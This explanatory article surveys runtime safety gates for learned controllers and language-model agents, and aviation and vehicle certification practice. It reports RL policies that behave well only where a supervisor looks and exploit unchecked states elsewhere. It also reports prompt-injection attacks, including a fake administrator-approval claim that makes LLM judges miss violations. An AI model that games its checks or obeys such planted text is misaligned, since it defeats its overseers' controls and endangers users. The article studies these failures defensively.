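Each method gave the same result in all 100 of its training runs. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa calculate future rewards as if nobody would change the agent's actions, so they ignore the supervisor. Empirical Sarsa accounts for later interventions but not for one in the current step, and it learned to go where there was no check. Evolution strategies, which score a whole policy by its total reward, produced a policy that behaved well where the supervisor looked and exploited the flaw elsewhere.

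The last policy succeeded because the supervisor judged its behaviour in the simulation rather than its real action. A gate that checked the real action against a correct rule would have stopped it. A policy can plan around a sound gate only by exploiting a false assumption that the proof relies on.

A policy trained without the gate is not tuned to the gate's mistakes, but it may propose many dangerous actions, and each one could get past an imperfect gate. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) found that including the safety filter in training improved final performance and reduced rapid switching between the policy and the filter.

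A policy trained with the gate's refusals as feedback can learn to propose fewer dangerous actions, as in *Turning Safety into Competence*. But the same training reinforces any dangerous action that earns high reward and passes the gate. Training with the gate is therefore safer than training without it if the gate is sound, but may be more dangerous if the gate has errors that let the policy earn reward through dangerous actions.

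A policy that plans can be worse still, because it may use a description of the gate to predict where a check is missing. It then needs no failed attempts to find the gap, so the training records may give no warning.

### Margins and hidden refusals

Safety margins work well against errors of a known size, such as a known amount of brake wear. But the policy will operate right up to the new limit, so a margin gives no protection against errors larger than the margin. It also doesn't stop a tool from bypassing the gate.

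Designers can also hide refusals from training, so that the policy does not learn to avoid them. The results for Q-learning show that this can work. In another test by Langlois and Everitt, agents trained with methods that ignore interventions left their off switch alone, as intended. But they also walked into a hazard that made their later actions partly random, because the methods ignored that effect too.

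Their proof for Q-learning also requires the agent to take every action in every state repeatedly. A gate that always blocks an action prevents this, so the proof does not show what the policy will learn about blocked actions.

Hiding the reasons for refusals can also make a system less useful. In one experiment by Kekatos and colleagues, a simple planner used the reason for each refusal to revise its plan. It still completed the task within the rules in 80.5 per cent of the 308 runs with a refusal. The researchers also tested whether the reasons helped an attacker and found no effect, but their sample was too small to rule one out.

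### Limiting how much the policy can choose

Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes a more radical remedy. The gate would require a proof that a solution is correct and that it is the only correct one. An AI system could then only give that solution or decline to answer, so its response would convey at most one bit of information. It could not choose, from many correct solutions, one with a hidden harmful effect.

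In Sha's sorting example, only one order is correct if all the items are different, so the unverified program can make the sorting faster but cannot change the result. If the specification is wrong, the only permitted answer may still be harmful, but the program did not select it for being harmful.

Where several solutions are acceptable, Ammann suggests limiting the *entropy* of the choice, the average amount of information it carries. A free choice among 1,024 equally likely solutions carries 10 bits. Limiting the number of options also limits the selection effect. If each of k candidates has probability p of being wrongly accepted, the risk of choosing a wrongly accepted one is at most k × p. With ten candidates and a p of one in 1,000, that risk is at most 1 per cent.

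An entropy limit alone is weaker because entropy is an average. A system that gives the standard answer 999 times in 1,000 and a harmful answer the other time has an entropy of only about 0.011 bits per answer. Engineers who want to prevent rare harmful choices therefore need to limit the options, or have the gate choose among acceptable solutions using randomness the policy does not control.

Commenters on Ammann's post added that the time an AI system takes to answer could carry information that the limit does not cover. They also said that small amounts of information add up, so people would have to restrict how often they use the system. One commenter asked what share of economically valuable work would have provably correct and unique solutions.

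The share is small for a vehicle because many accelerations are safe at any moment. A rule could require the highest safe acceleration, which is unique, but then the gate could calculate it without a policy. At ten commands a second, even one bit per command would add up to 36,000 bits an hour.

### Testing the policy that will actually run

Engineers can test a gate for errors on the actions the trained policy proposes instead of on ordinary behaviour. They can also train a separate policy to cause failures in simulation and see whether the gate stops it, as Saunders and colleagues did in Pong. Both tests are more informative than a long record of gentle driving.

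The gate is still needed even when there is evidence that a policy has learned to avoid danger. Saunders and colleagues also trained agents that lost reward for causing disasters but had no gate to block those disasters. In Pong, the agent never completely stopped causing disasters, because it gradually forgot the penalty and had to cause more disasters to relearn it.

Tests are least reliable for a policy that behaves differently when someone is checking. The policy trained with evolution strategies would have passed any number of tests in the simulation. Knowing how it was trained would have been more useful, because its training method rewards whatever scores highest under supervision.

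## Gates for language-model agents, where the check itself can err

The vehicle's gate compares two distances. A gate for a language-model agent may have to decide whether an email contains private data, and it can get this wrong even if all its information is correct.

In such an agent, a language model reads a request and proposes *tool calls*, which are structured commands such as "transfer £50 to this account" or "delete this file". Ordinary software carries out each call and returns the result, and the model proposes the next one. The gate checks each call before it reaches the tool. Unlike the vehicle's gate, this one rarely needs a fallback, because refusing a call is usually harmless. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt, Wei and Sun, 2025) gives an exception, a household robot that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. If the gate only stopped the robot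 in the hallway, the stove would stay on.

Ray's theorem shows that a gate can enforce rules such as spending caps exactly, because these rules depend only on facts the software already has. To enforce rules that depend on what a text means, the gate needs a *judge*, usually another language model, and the judge sometimes errs.

Agents also face deliberate attacks. In a *prompt injection*, an attacker plants instructions in something the model reads, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them.

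### Rules that ordinary code can check

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, developed a small language for writing such rules. Each rule names an event, a condition and a response. In their example, a user asks an agent to send $100 to Bob:

1. The model proposes a transfer, which triggers the rule.
2. The gate checks whether the recipient is a verified family member.
3. If not, the gate pauses the transfer and asks the user to confirm it.

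Other responses stop the task, carry out a preset action or ask the model to reconsider.

In tests with a simulated household robot, the agent carried out up to 79 per cent of dangerous instructions without the rules, depending on the type of hazard. With the rules, it carried out none, but its success on safe tasks fell from 58.6 to 54.3 per cent. One rule, which lets the robot pour liquid only onto listed objects such as houseplants, prevented 96 dangerous cases. Checking a condition took about a millisecond, while an average run took almost ten seconds.

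The results for an agent that writes and runs code are harder to interpret. The agent tried to run 422 programs in response to risky instructions, and the rules flagged 333 of them (79 per cent). In two of the 25 risk categories, the programs did not contain the flaw that the category covers. Without those two categories, the rules flagged 91 per cent. The researchers then inspected the flagged programs and let 58 run because they were harmless.

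The researchers had written these rules from descriptions of the risks they were testing, so the results give little evidence of how well such rules work against hazards nobody has described. When OpenAI's o1 model wrote the rules instead, some protected only the files named in the examples, and another did not classify a kettle full of wine as unsafe to heat. A rule against dangerous pouring banned all pouring, even onto plants.

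In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) also proved that their checking program allows a call only if the call satisfies the formal meaning of the rules. They wrote the program and its rules in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The proof protects the agent's users only if the gate's information is true and every call that matters passes through the gate.

They turned parts of the written policies of a simulated shop, airline and phone company into 45 rules. Without the gate, agents based on five models executed at least 33 calls that the rules forbid. With it, they executed none. The gate lowered task success from 72.7 to 68.9 per cent, or to 70.9 per cent when each refusal named the broken rule. A language model that reviewed the runs found policy violations in 9.7 per cent of them without the gate and 5.6 per cent with it. Some of the remaining violations may be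 the reviewer's mistakes, but the 45 rules also leave out parts of the written policies.

In another test, the agent had permission to read a customer's records but not to change anything. The success rate of direct attacks fell from 57.9 to 5.9 per cent, but the success rate on legitimate tasks also fell, from 53.1 to 12.5 per cent. It stayed the same for the phone company, whose legitimate tasks required no changes. The gate applied its rules correctly, but the permissions were too narrow for most of the tasks.

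### Predicting violations from recorded runs

ProbGuard tries to intervene before a violation is imminent. It works in three steps:

1. Engineers record runs of the agent and reduce each moment to a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the robot is in the kitchen.
2. A program counts how often each combination of facts follows each other one. The counts give a *Markov chain*, a model that assigns a probability to each possible next state.
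3. During operation, the monitor calculates the probability that the run will stay safe from the current state, and intervenes if it is below a threshold.

Wang, Poskitt, Wei and Sun used a household robot to test two monitor responses: stopping the task and adding a warning to the model's prompt.

| Response | Threshold | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
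| Stop | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop | 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Warnings preserved far more of the agent's usefulness, but the model can ignore a warning, so this version doesn't enforce anything.

In a driving simulator, at a threshold of 0.3, the monitor raised an alarm before all seven violations and raised no false alarms. The warnings came between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds before the violation, and the shortest was too short to be useful. At a threshold of 0.5, the monitor raised false alarms in 75 per cent of safe cases.

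The researchers used only 30 recorded runs for each household task. They calculate that guaranteeing accuracy to within 10 percentage points, at 95 per cent confidence, would take between 530 and about 100,000 runs.

ProbGuard's Markov chain describes the agent's behavior as well as its surroundings, so its probabilities apply only to the agent in the recordings. If developers replace the language model, they have to record new runs and learn the chain again, however many runs of the old agent they have. The proof for Black-Box Simplex does not have this limitation, because it holds whatever policy proposes the actions.

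### A verified rule that depends on an unverified reader

Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, combined a formal proof with rules that a language model writes:

1. A user states a rule in ordinary words, such as "the agent cannot send emails to non-company addresses".
2. A language model writes a short program that decides whether to allow an action, and a formal statement of what the program must do.
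3. The system looks for ambiguities, asks the user about them if possible, and tests the program.
4. Nagini, a verification tool for Python, tries to prove that the program satisfies the formal statement. If the proof fails, the model revises its work.
5. During operation, a language model reads the agent's proposed action and extracts the facts the program needs, such as the recipients' addresses. The program then allows or refuses the action.

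The proof covers the program, but not the formal statement or the extraction of facts. Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge that a person has to check the formal statement. The instructions for the rule-writing model include an example of extraction in which a user wants to email "Dona Jhonson" without giving an address, and the extraction step supplies dona@example.com. If the agent then sent the email to a different address, the verified program would have checked the wrong one.

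On a set of simulated attacks, VeriGuard reduced the average attack success rate to zero, from between 50 and 64 per cent depending on the model. A simpler guard, in which a language model judged each action directly, also reduced it to zero. When the researchers added VeriGuard's components one at a time, attack success reached zero before they added the formal proof, so the experiments don't show that the proof made the agents safer. VeriGuard's measured advantage over the simpler guard was that it interfered less with the agents' tasks. An agent based on Claude Sonnet 4 completed 85.1 per cent of its tasks with VeriGuard and 68.3 per cent with the simpler guard.

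The response to a violation also made a large difference. Ending the task stopped every attack, but the agent completed no tasks. Blocking only the offending tool call also stopped every attack, and the agent completed 44.6 per cent of its tasks. Asking the agent for a new plan alone raised task completion to 62.1 per cent but let 11.9 per cent of attacks succeed. Doing both stopped every attack, and the agent completed 63.3 per cent of its tasks.

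### Missed violations and false refusals

A judge that reads every call is slower than a rule check, but the delay is often tolerable and is a less serious problem than the judge's errors. *StepGuard* (2026) measured about 0.6 seconds per call for its own judge, or 7 per cent of total task time.

Ray studies a judge that gives each action a risk score. The gate refuses every action that scores at or above a threshold. Lowering the threshold makes the gate miss fewer violations but refuse more harmless actions. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, the information the judge uses sets a minimum rate of false refusals for each miss rate. Combining judges that use the same information cannot lower this minimum, but better information can.

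One of Ray's synthetic examples shows how steep the trade-off can be. Scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the mean is 0 for harmless actions and 2.5 for violations. A gate that misses 5 per cent of violations then has to refuse 20 per cent of harmless actions. If the agent takes 20 actions and the total risk must stay below 5 per cent, the gate may miss only 0.25 per cent of violations at each step, so it has to refuse 62 per cent of harmless actions.

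### Setting the threshold from examples

Engineers don't know the true distribution of scores, so they have to choose the threshold from examples. Suppose an episode, one complete run of the agent, has H steps, and let δ be the highest acceptable probability that the gate lets a violation through during the episode. Ray's method allows a risk of δ/H at each step.

Engineers collect n known violations and have the judge score them. They calculate (n + 1) × δ/H and round it down to a whole number k. The k-th lowest score becomes the threshold. If k is zero, the gate blocks every action.

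The method works because a new violation from the same source is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the ranking. The probability that it scores below the threshold is therefore at most k/(n + 1), which is no more than δ/H. Adding this up over H steps gives at most δ. The guarantee holds on average over the sets of examples the engineers might have collected, so a particular gate can be worse.

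Ray tested 23 judges on 97 user requests and 35 attack goals from AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection. Only half of the attack goals, 17 or 18, were available to set each threshold, which was too few for a 5 per cent target on a single step. Even with 18, (18 + 1) × 0.05 is 0.95, which rounds down to zero, so all 23 gates refused everything. Nineteen examples would have been enough for a single step, but episodes of 20 steps would require 399 for the same target.

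With a 10 per cent target, k is 1, so the threshold is the lowest score of any example. A single violation that looks harmless can then make the gate extremely strict. With the Gemma-2-9B model as judge, the gate missed 1 per cent of violations but refused 78 per cent of harmless requests. On a separate set of 60 tool calls, where violations were easier to recognise, a gate with a 7-billion-parameter judge and the same target missed 6.4 per cent of violations and refused only 3 per cent of harmless calls.

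The gate in the AgentDojo test also lacked information that a real gate could use. Whether an agent may send a file can depend on who gave the instruction. Ray made 123 pairs of cases in which the action was the same but the instruction came from the user in one case and from text returned by a tool in the other. A 7-billion-parameter judge gave the unauthorised action a higher risk score in 116 pairs. A 3-billion-parameter judge did so in only 15 and gave equal scores in the other 108.

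### When an attacker writes what the judge reads

The ranking argument fails if violations during operation differ from the examples, and an attacker can make them differ. Ray added a short claim that an administrator had already approved the action. With the threshold fixed at 0.5, the share of violations that Gemma-2-9B missed rose from 23 to 80 per cent. Misses clearly increased for eight of the 11 judges tested. Two Claude models missed fewer violations with the claim, though this could be chance.

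If an attacker can raise the miss rate by at most η at each step, the limit on the episode's risk becomes δ + Hη. With 20 steps and an η of 5 percentage points, this exceeds 100 per cent, so the certificate guarantees nothing. Engineers can compensate by calibrating to δ/H − η only if they have established that η is smaller than δ/H. Testing attacks cannot establish this, because an untested attack may raise the miss rate further.

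The same claim of approval would not affect a spending cap, because the check uses only the amount and the recipient.

### What happened in live runs

Ray also ran a small agent, based on the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, through 949 AgentDojo episodes without a gate and with each of two gates.

| Judge | Threshold | Calls refused | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
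| None | – | 0% | 4.7% | 25.4% |
| 7 billion parameters | 0.7 | 12% | 3.2% | 24.3% |
| 3 billion parameters | 0.5 | 78% | 0.4% | 18.0% |

The stricter gate cut the number of successful attacks from 45 to 4, a drop far too large to be due to chance. The other gate cut the number to 30, a drop that could be due to chance.

But the stricter gate may have stopped many attacks just by refusing so many calls. Suppose a gate refused calls at random, at the same rate as this one in each type of task, and the agent never retried. About 14 of the 45 attacks would get through if each needed one call, and about five would if each needed two, which is close to the four that Ray observed.

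The drawback was clearest in the 560 episodes of office work, where no attack succeeded even without a gate. The stricter gate blocked 85 per cent of calls there and reduced the share of tasks completed from 26.4 to 16.3 per cent.

The judge's results on static examples did not predict how well it worked in a live gate. Gemma-2-9B was among the better judges in the static test, but when Ray used it in a live gate for banking tasks, its strictest setting refused 35 per cent of calls and reduced successful attacks only from 12 to 9.

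### Attacks that occur only with the gate

A refusal changes what the agent does next. In *OSGuard* (2026), for example, the agent receives an explanation of each refusal and proposes a revised action. Without an explanation, the agent may still try another tool or move on to a different part of the task, where it may encounter another malicious instruction.

Ray compared 389 matching episodes with and without each gate. Thirty-four attacks succeeded only without the stricter gate, and five succeeded only with it. For the other gate, the figures were 29 and 22. Random variation may explain some of these cases, because on the same tasks, 45 attacks succeeded against the agent without a gate in the first experiment and 38 in this one.

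The problem would exist even without random variation. Suppose two agents each make two proposals, and each agent's first proposal is a violation half the time. If the gate allows the first proposal, the second is always harmless. If the gate refuses it, agent A's second proposal is still harmless, but agent B tries another approach, which is a violation half the time. The judge gives every proposal the same score.

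To prevent every violation, the gate has to refuse each agent's first proposal. It can then allow A's second proposal but has to refuse B's. As a result, it refuses an average of half a harmless proposal per run for A and one for B. Logs recorded without a gate would be identical for both agents because they contain no refusals. Ray proves that no method using only such logs and the judge's scores can determine, for every agent of this kind, how many harmless proposals the gate must refuse on average to prevent every violation.

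Developers therefore cannot evaluate a fallible gate just by counting the violations it would have blocked in old logs. They need live runs with the gate in place, repeated when the agent changes. The calibrated threshold has a similar weakness. If an agent rewords a refused request, its later violations may no longer resemble the examples used to set the threshold, even without an attacker.

A sound gate avoids this problem for safety, because its guarantee covers every sequence of actions the agent might propose, including actions proposed after a refusal. But for any gate, measuring how many tasks the agent still completes requires live runs.

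### What the gate replaces

Frontier language models have no offline proof of safety for a gate to replace. Verifiers cannot handle networks of that size, and most of the harms people want to prevent have no formal definition. Developers instead rely on training, instructions and tests.

Training changes how often a model misbehaves, but Ramnauth and colleagues note that its guarantees are statistical, because the training data cover only a tiny part of the situations a model may face. Their runtime system cannot give an absolute guarantee either, because it must estimate the state of a conversation and apply social norms that are hard to turn into precise criteria.

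Instructions can help considerably even when no gate enforces them. In *AgentGuard*, Dai and Wang (2026) derived 15 rules from recorded failures of coding agents and added the relevant ones to the agent's instructions. On tasks that each contained a step designed to provoke bad behaviour, the share of runs with abnormal behaviour fell from 69.0 to 26.7 per cent, and successful completion rose from 21.7 to 35.0 per cent.

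If an exact gate checks every transfer against the spending cap, developers need no evidence that the model respects the cap. If the gate relies on a fallible judge, the overall risk still depends on how often the model proposes violations, as well as on the judge's measured error rate.

Suppose a model proposes a violation at one step in 1,000, and the judge misses 10 per cent of violations. If these events are independent, the probability that at least one violation gets through in 20 steps is about 0.2 per cent, compared with 2 per cent without the gate. If an attacker's text makes the model propose a violation at every step, the probability with the same judge rises to 88 per cent. It could be higher if the text also misleads the judge.

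## Evidence from aircraft and vehicles, and what certifiers accept

Nobody can prove that a human pilot will always fly safely, but the US Air Force has used a runtime check to guard against pilots' mistakes since 2014. Software in many of its F-16 fighters takes over from the pilot when a crash is imminent.

### The ground collision system on the F-16

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) prevents crashes in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* attributes 75 per cent of F-16 deaths to these crashes and estimates that the system can prevent 98 per cent of the crashes. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, they usually happen because hard manoeuvres make pilots faint or lose their sense of direction, or because a busy pilot concentrates on a target for too long.

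During flight, the software repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would take if the autopilot began a recovery at that moment, rolling the wings level and then pulling up at about five times the force of gravity. The software compares this path with a stored map of the terrain. The pilot keeps control as long as the path clears the ground by a set margin. When it no longer does, the autopilot flies the recovery, and the pilot regains control once the aircraft is heading clear of the terrain.

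The trigger can't be a fixed altitude, because the height needed for a recovery depends on how the aircraft is flying. At a steady 250 m/s, an aircraft in a 30-degree dive with level wings would lose about 210 m while pulling up. If it first had to spend one second rolling upright, it would lose another 125 m.

Fighter pilots often fly low on purpose, and they would not accept a system that kept interrupting them. The designers therefore required the system first to do no harm, then not to impede the pilot, and only then to prevent collisions, so it intervenes very late. In its first save, it pulled an F-16 out of a steep strafing attack a split second before impact, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Popular Science describes two later cases in which the pilots had fainted and the system took over at about 2,600 and 4,000 feet above the ground. Defence Blog reports that pilots can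 also override the system.

The Air Force Research Laboratory credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-16, counts 12 F-16s and 13 pilots, and EurAsian Times' *F-22 'Disaster Averted'* adds three F-22s. These rescues are strong evidence that the trigger and the recovery work on real aircraft, but calculating a failure rate would also require the number of crashes the system failed to prevent.

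### Replacing the pilot with a learned policy

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), an industry standard for gates on aircraft, uses a ground collision avoidance system as an example. It treats the pilot as the "unassured function" because even a licensed pilot may on rare occasions be disoriented or unconscious.

The collision prediction uses the aircraft's state, the recovery manoeuvre and the terrain, so it would be the same if a neural network were flying. Engineers have already adapted ground collision avoidance systems for unmanned aircraft. But the F-16's safety record would not carry over, because it also depends on how rarely pilots need the system to intervene.

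If a gate misses 2 per cent of the crashes it should prevent, pilots who head for the ground once in 100,000 flights will crash once in five million. A badly trained policy that heads for the ground once in 100 flights will crash once in 5,000.

Handing back control is also riskier with a learned policy. In both fainting incidents, the pilots regained consciousness during the pull-up and helped with the recovery. A network that dived because it misread an image may dive again as soon as it regains control, since the network has not changed. The override lets a pilot reject a false alarm, but a learned policy might use it to reject a correct one, so engineers would need evidence that the policy uses it properly.

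The system also protects against only one kind of accident. The pilot still has to avoid other aircraft, manage fuel and choose where to land. Engineers who replaced the pilot with an unproved policy would need gates for those tasks too, or evidence that the policy handles them.

### A standard that accepts an unproved component

Aircraft developers normally have to show that they built each piece of software with rigour that matches the harm it could do. ASTM offers checks during operation "as an alternative to design-time assurance". Its standard, written mainly for unmanned aircraft, covers any component not built to the usual aviation rules, including neural networks and parts made for cars.

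The evidence then has to come from the parts around the component. One part checks incoming data, a monitor looks for dangerous behaviour, a recovery function provides a fallback, and a switch selects which output reaches the aircraft. Developers assess what would happen if the unproved component failed to decide how much evidence these parts need. If that failure could destroy the aircraft, the monitor and the fallback need the strictest evidence.

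The standard also requires developers to calculate where the protection works. For each recovery function i, they find the set of states Rᵢ in which it can keep the aircraft safe. For each monitor j, they find the set Mⱼ in which it can detect misbehaviour. The system may operate only in the states that belong to both unions:

(R₁ ∪ R₂ ∪ …) ∩ (M₁ ∪ M₂ ∪ …)

If the only monitor works up to 100 m/s and the only recovery function up to 80 m/s, the aircraft must not exceed 80 m/s. With several hazards, the formula can be too generous, because it counts a state as covered even if the monitor there detects only low altitude and the recovery function handles only engine failure. Developers can avoid this by calculating coverage separately for each hazard.

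The standard recommends, but does not require, that developers avoid using a gate to make up for a badly designed component. The warning uses "should", which ASTM reserves for recommendations, rather than "shall", which marks requirements. The passages on acceptable false alarm rates and on avoiding frequent switching also use "should". The binding requirements mainly concern the gate, its data and the fallback. ASTM also expects the approach to let developers update the unproved component after certification with few changes to the approval, which is the main practical benefit of separating the safety case from the policy.

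However, meeting an industry standard is not by itself enough to get permission to fly. When ASTM revised the standard in 2021, no accepted formal guidance existed for certifying commercial unmanned aircraft with such components.

### What aviation regulators ask about the network

Aviation authorities classify functions by the worst effect of a failure. Level A, the strictest, applies if a failure could be catastrophic. ARP4754A, an established guideline for developing aircraft systems, relaxes this requirement when two independent components would both have to fail to cause a catastrophe. Developers can then build one to level A and the other to a lower level, though not below C. A conventional monitor can therefore reduce, but not eliminate, the evidence needed for the component it guards.

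That remaining evidence is hard to provide for a neural network. The usual process breaks the system's requirements down until they account for the behaviour of each part. But a trained network's behaviour comes largely from its training data, and often no written requirement explains a particular output.

In the United States, the FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) distinguishes networks that stay fixed after training from those that keep learning in service. According to a passage quoted by Unmanned Airspace, the safety work for a fixed network takes place during design and validation and must be repeated for each new version. That requirement is hard to reconcile with ASTM's hope that developers could update the component with little new approval work.

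*Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a report on research for the FAA, assesses gates as one way to reduce the risks of learned components. It recommends new standards and certification processes designed for AI.

An FAA-sponsored study, *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026), shows what engineers might still have to establish about a neural network that has protection around it. The study considers a hypothetical level A system that keeps an aircraft on the runway's centre line after touchdown. Three cameras send images to three separate units, and a neural network in each unit estimates the aircraft's sideways distance from the centre line and the angle of its nose. A conventional flight computer combines the estimates and steers through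 the autopilot.

Paul and colleagues require evidence for three claims:

- The written requirements express what people want the component to do.
- The component meets those requirements under foreseeable conditions.
- Nothing else in the component has an unacceptable effect.

The last claim is difficult to support because engineers cannot trace each part of a network to a requirement. The network may also give a wrong answer for an ordinary image unlike those in its training data. Paul and colleagues therefore allow later components to catch such errors. For example, the flight computer must announce a failure if the three estimates disagree for ten cycles in a row.

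Even with this protection, developers still have to show that the training data suit the expected conditions, and test the finished network on data that did not influence its development. The study's example network learned from 179,327 simulated runway images, and its average squared error was four to six times higher at night than in other conditions. If all three units used this network, they might make similar errors at night, and a check for disagreement would not detect them. The study does not represent FAA policy.

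Earlier work on a similar task by He and Schumann, at NASA's Ames Research Center, also used both kinds of evidence. A network steered an unmanned aircraft along a runway using a camera. They combined statistical analysis of the network with a runtime monitor to help meet objectives set by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA).

EASA comes closest to accepting a check in place of advance verification in its rules for software tools. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) writes that a tool may need no qualification, the formal evidence that it is fit for use, if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. The same reasoning underlies Sha's sorting example. But the passage concerns tools that approved organisations use, not a network that flies an aircraft. For AI systems in general, EASA still asks in the same paper how developers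 chose the data, whether the network copes with new and disturbed inputs, and how they will detect a decline in performance. The amount of evidence needed depends on the risk and on how far people rely on the system.

EASA is still developing its detailed rules. In November 2025, it proposed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the European Union's AI Act. In June 2026, it published draft guidance that also covers reinforcement learning and systems that operate with no person present. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the draft's opening chapters, describes two ideas relevant to gates. First, in the most automated systems, an independent program could take over the role of a human monitor. Second, an AI system could qualify for an assurance requirement one level lower if its developers show that it makes operations safer overall, but not where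 a failure could be catastrophic. Adding a monitor would not be enough by itself to qualify for the lower level.

### A small car with a real gate

Tests on physical machines show how well a gate works when its model does not exactly match reality, which the F-16 simulations of Black-Box Simplex could not show. In *On Using Real-Time Reachability for the Safety Assurance of Machine Learning Controllers*, Musau, Hamilton and colleagues built a gate for a one-tenth-scale racing car. They tested the gate with four learned steering policies, ranging from a single table of weights to a camera-based network with about 1.6 million parameters.

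Twenty times a second, the gate calculated every position the car could reach in the next second if it kept its current steering and throttle. It represented these positions as boxes and checked whether any box touched a wall or an obstacle. If one did, the gate repeated the calculation with smaller time steps, because large steps make the boxes bigger than necessary. If it still found a possible collision, a simple controller steered the car towards open space. The policy regained control after 25 safe checks in a row, or 1.25 seconds.

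In simulation, the car hit something in 93 of 1,440 runs. More than half of these collisions happened at 1.5 m/s, the highest speed tested, with policies trained to imitate another controller. The researchers had chosen the one-second prediction because the real car could stop within that time, but the simulated car had different friction and needed a longer warning. A longer prediction eliminated these collisions in further runs.

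The real car had no collisions in 80 runs, but the policies seldom controlled it. The table compares how often each policy was in control at 1 m/s, without obstacles on the track. The figures for the real car come from runs in which the gate had up to 25 milliseconds for each check.

| Policy | In control, simulation | In control, real car |
|---|---|---|
| Camera-based network | 79% | 10% |
| Distance sensors, trained by imitation | 95% | 14% |
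| Distance sensors, trained by reinforcement learning | 11% | 10% |
| Single table of weights | 50% | 24% |

Most of the real track was less than a metre wide. At 1 m/s, the car travels a metre during the predicted second, so the check often predicted that a fixed steering angle would lead into a wall, even if the policy would have corrected it in time. The policies also performed worse on the real car than in simulation. The 80 runs therefore tested the fallback more than the learned policies. Even if the runs were independent, the true collision rate could be as high as 3.7 per cent per run, at 95 per cent confidence.

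Nobody had verified the fallback, and the gate did not check whether the fallback could still avoid a collision after the policy's command. Musau and colleagues acknowledge that the car could therefore enter an unrecoverable state. The newer robot tests by Corsi and colleagues are too few to show that failures would be as rare as aviation or road traffic requires.

### Doers and checkers in road vehicles

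Developers of self-driving cars often divide the software into a *doer*, which plans the driving, and a *checker*, which decides whether the plan is safe. Philip Koopman, who studies autonomous vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, has examined how much evidence each needs. If the division works, the doer's mistakes cannot cause an accident, so only the checker and the fallback have to meet a strict standard such as ISO 26262, the main functional safety standard for road vehicles. The doer can have a lower rating.

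Koopman tests this claim by supposing that the doer, including any sensors and actuators without a safety rating, knows the whole design and tries to cause as much harm as possible. If it could succeed, it is relevant to safety, and its developers have to build it to a correspondingly high standard. They may argue that such a failure is unlikely, but they need strong evidence for that.

Some common designs fail this test because their safety depends on the doer reporting its own faults. A safety layer may intervene only when the driving software stops sending a regular signal that it is running, but a timer can keep sending that signal after much of the software has crashed. A self-test has a similar weakness, because software can work exactly as designed and still choose a dangerous path.

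Letting the doer override the checker also makes the doer relevant to safety. Developers may be tempted to allow this because a simple checker often blocks safe actions. For example, it might require so much space around obstacles that the car cannot enter a narrow alley, even though the planner has found a safe path. But if the planner can override the checker, a fault in the planner can also send the car into a wall. Koopman's alternative is to accept the restriction or build a more capable checker, though the latter increases the amount of software that needs strong evidence.

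Koopman also proposes defining some conditions as safe and others as unsafe, with a gap between them. The car drives itself in safe conditions, a fallback takes over in unsafe ones, and a person has to supervise in the gap. Developers can narrow the gap as they improve the checker. Until they close it, they need either a supervisor or evidence about the policy in the remaining conditions.

The division works better for planning than for perception. A checker can calculate whether a planned path hits a known obstacle, but it first has to know where the obstacles are. *Certified Control* (Chow, Richmond and colleagues) therefore includes the monitor, sensor hardware, low-level controls and actuators in the small set of parts that must be trustworthy. If the checker instead gets its obstacle list from the planner's own neural network, the planner and checker will both miss any pedestrian the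 network misses. The network is then part of the checker, and its developers have to provide evidence that meets the checker's standard.
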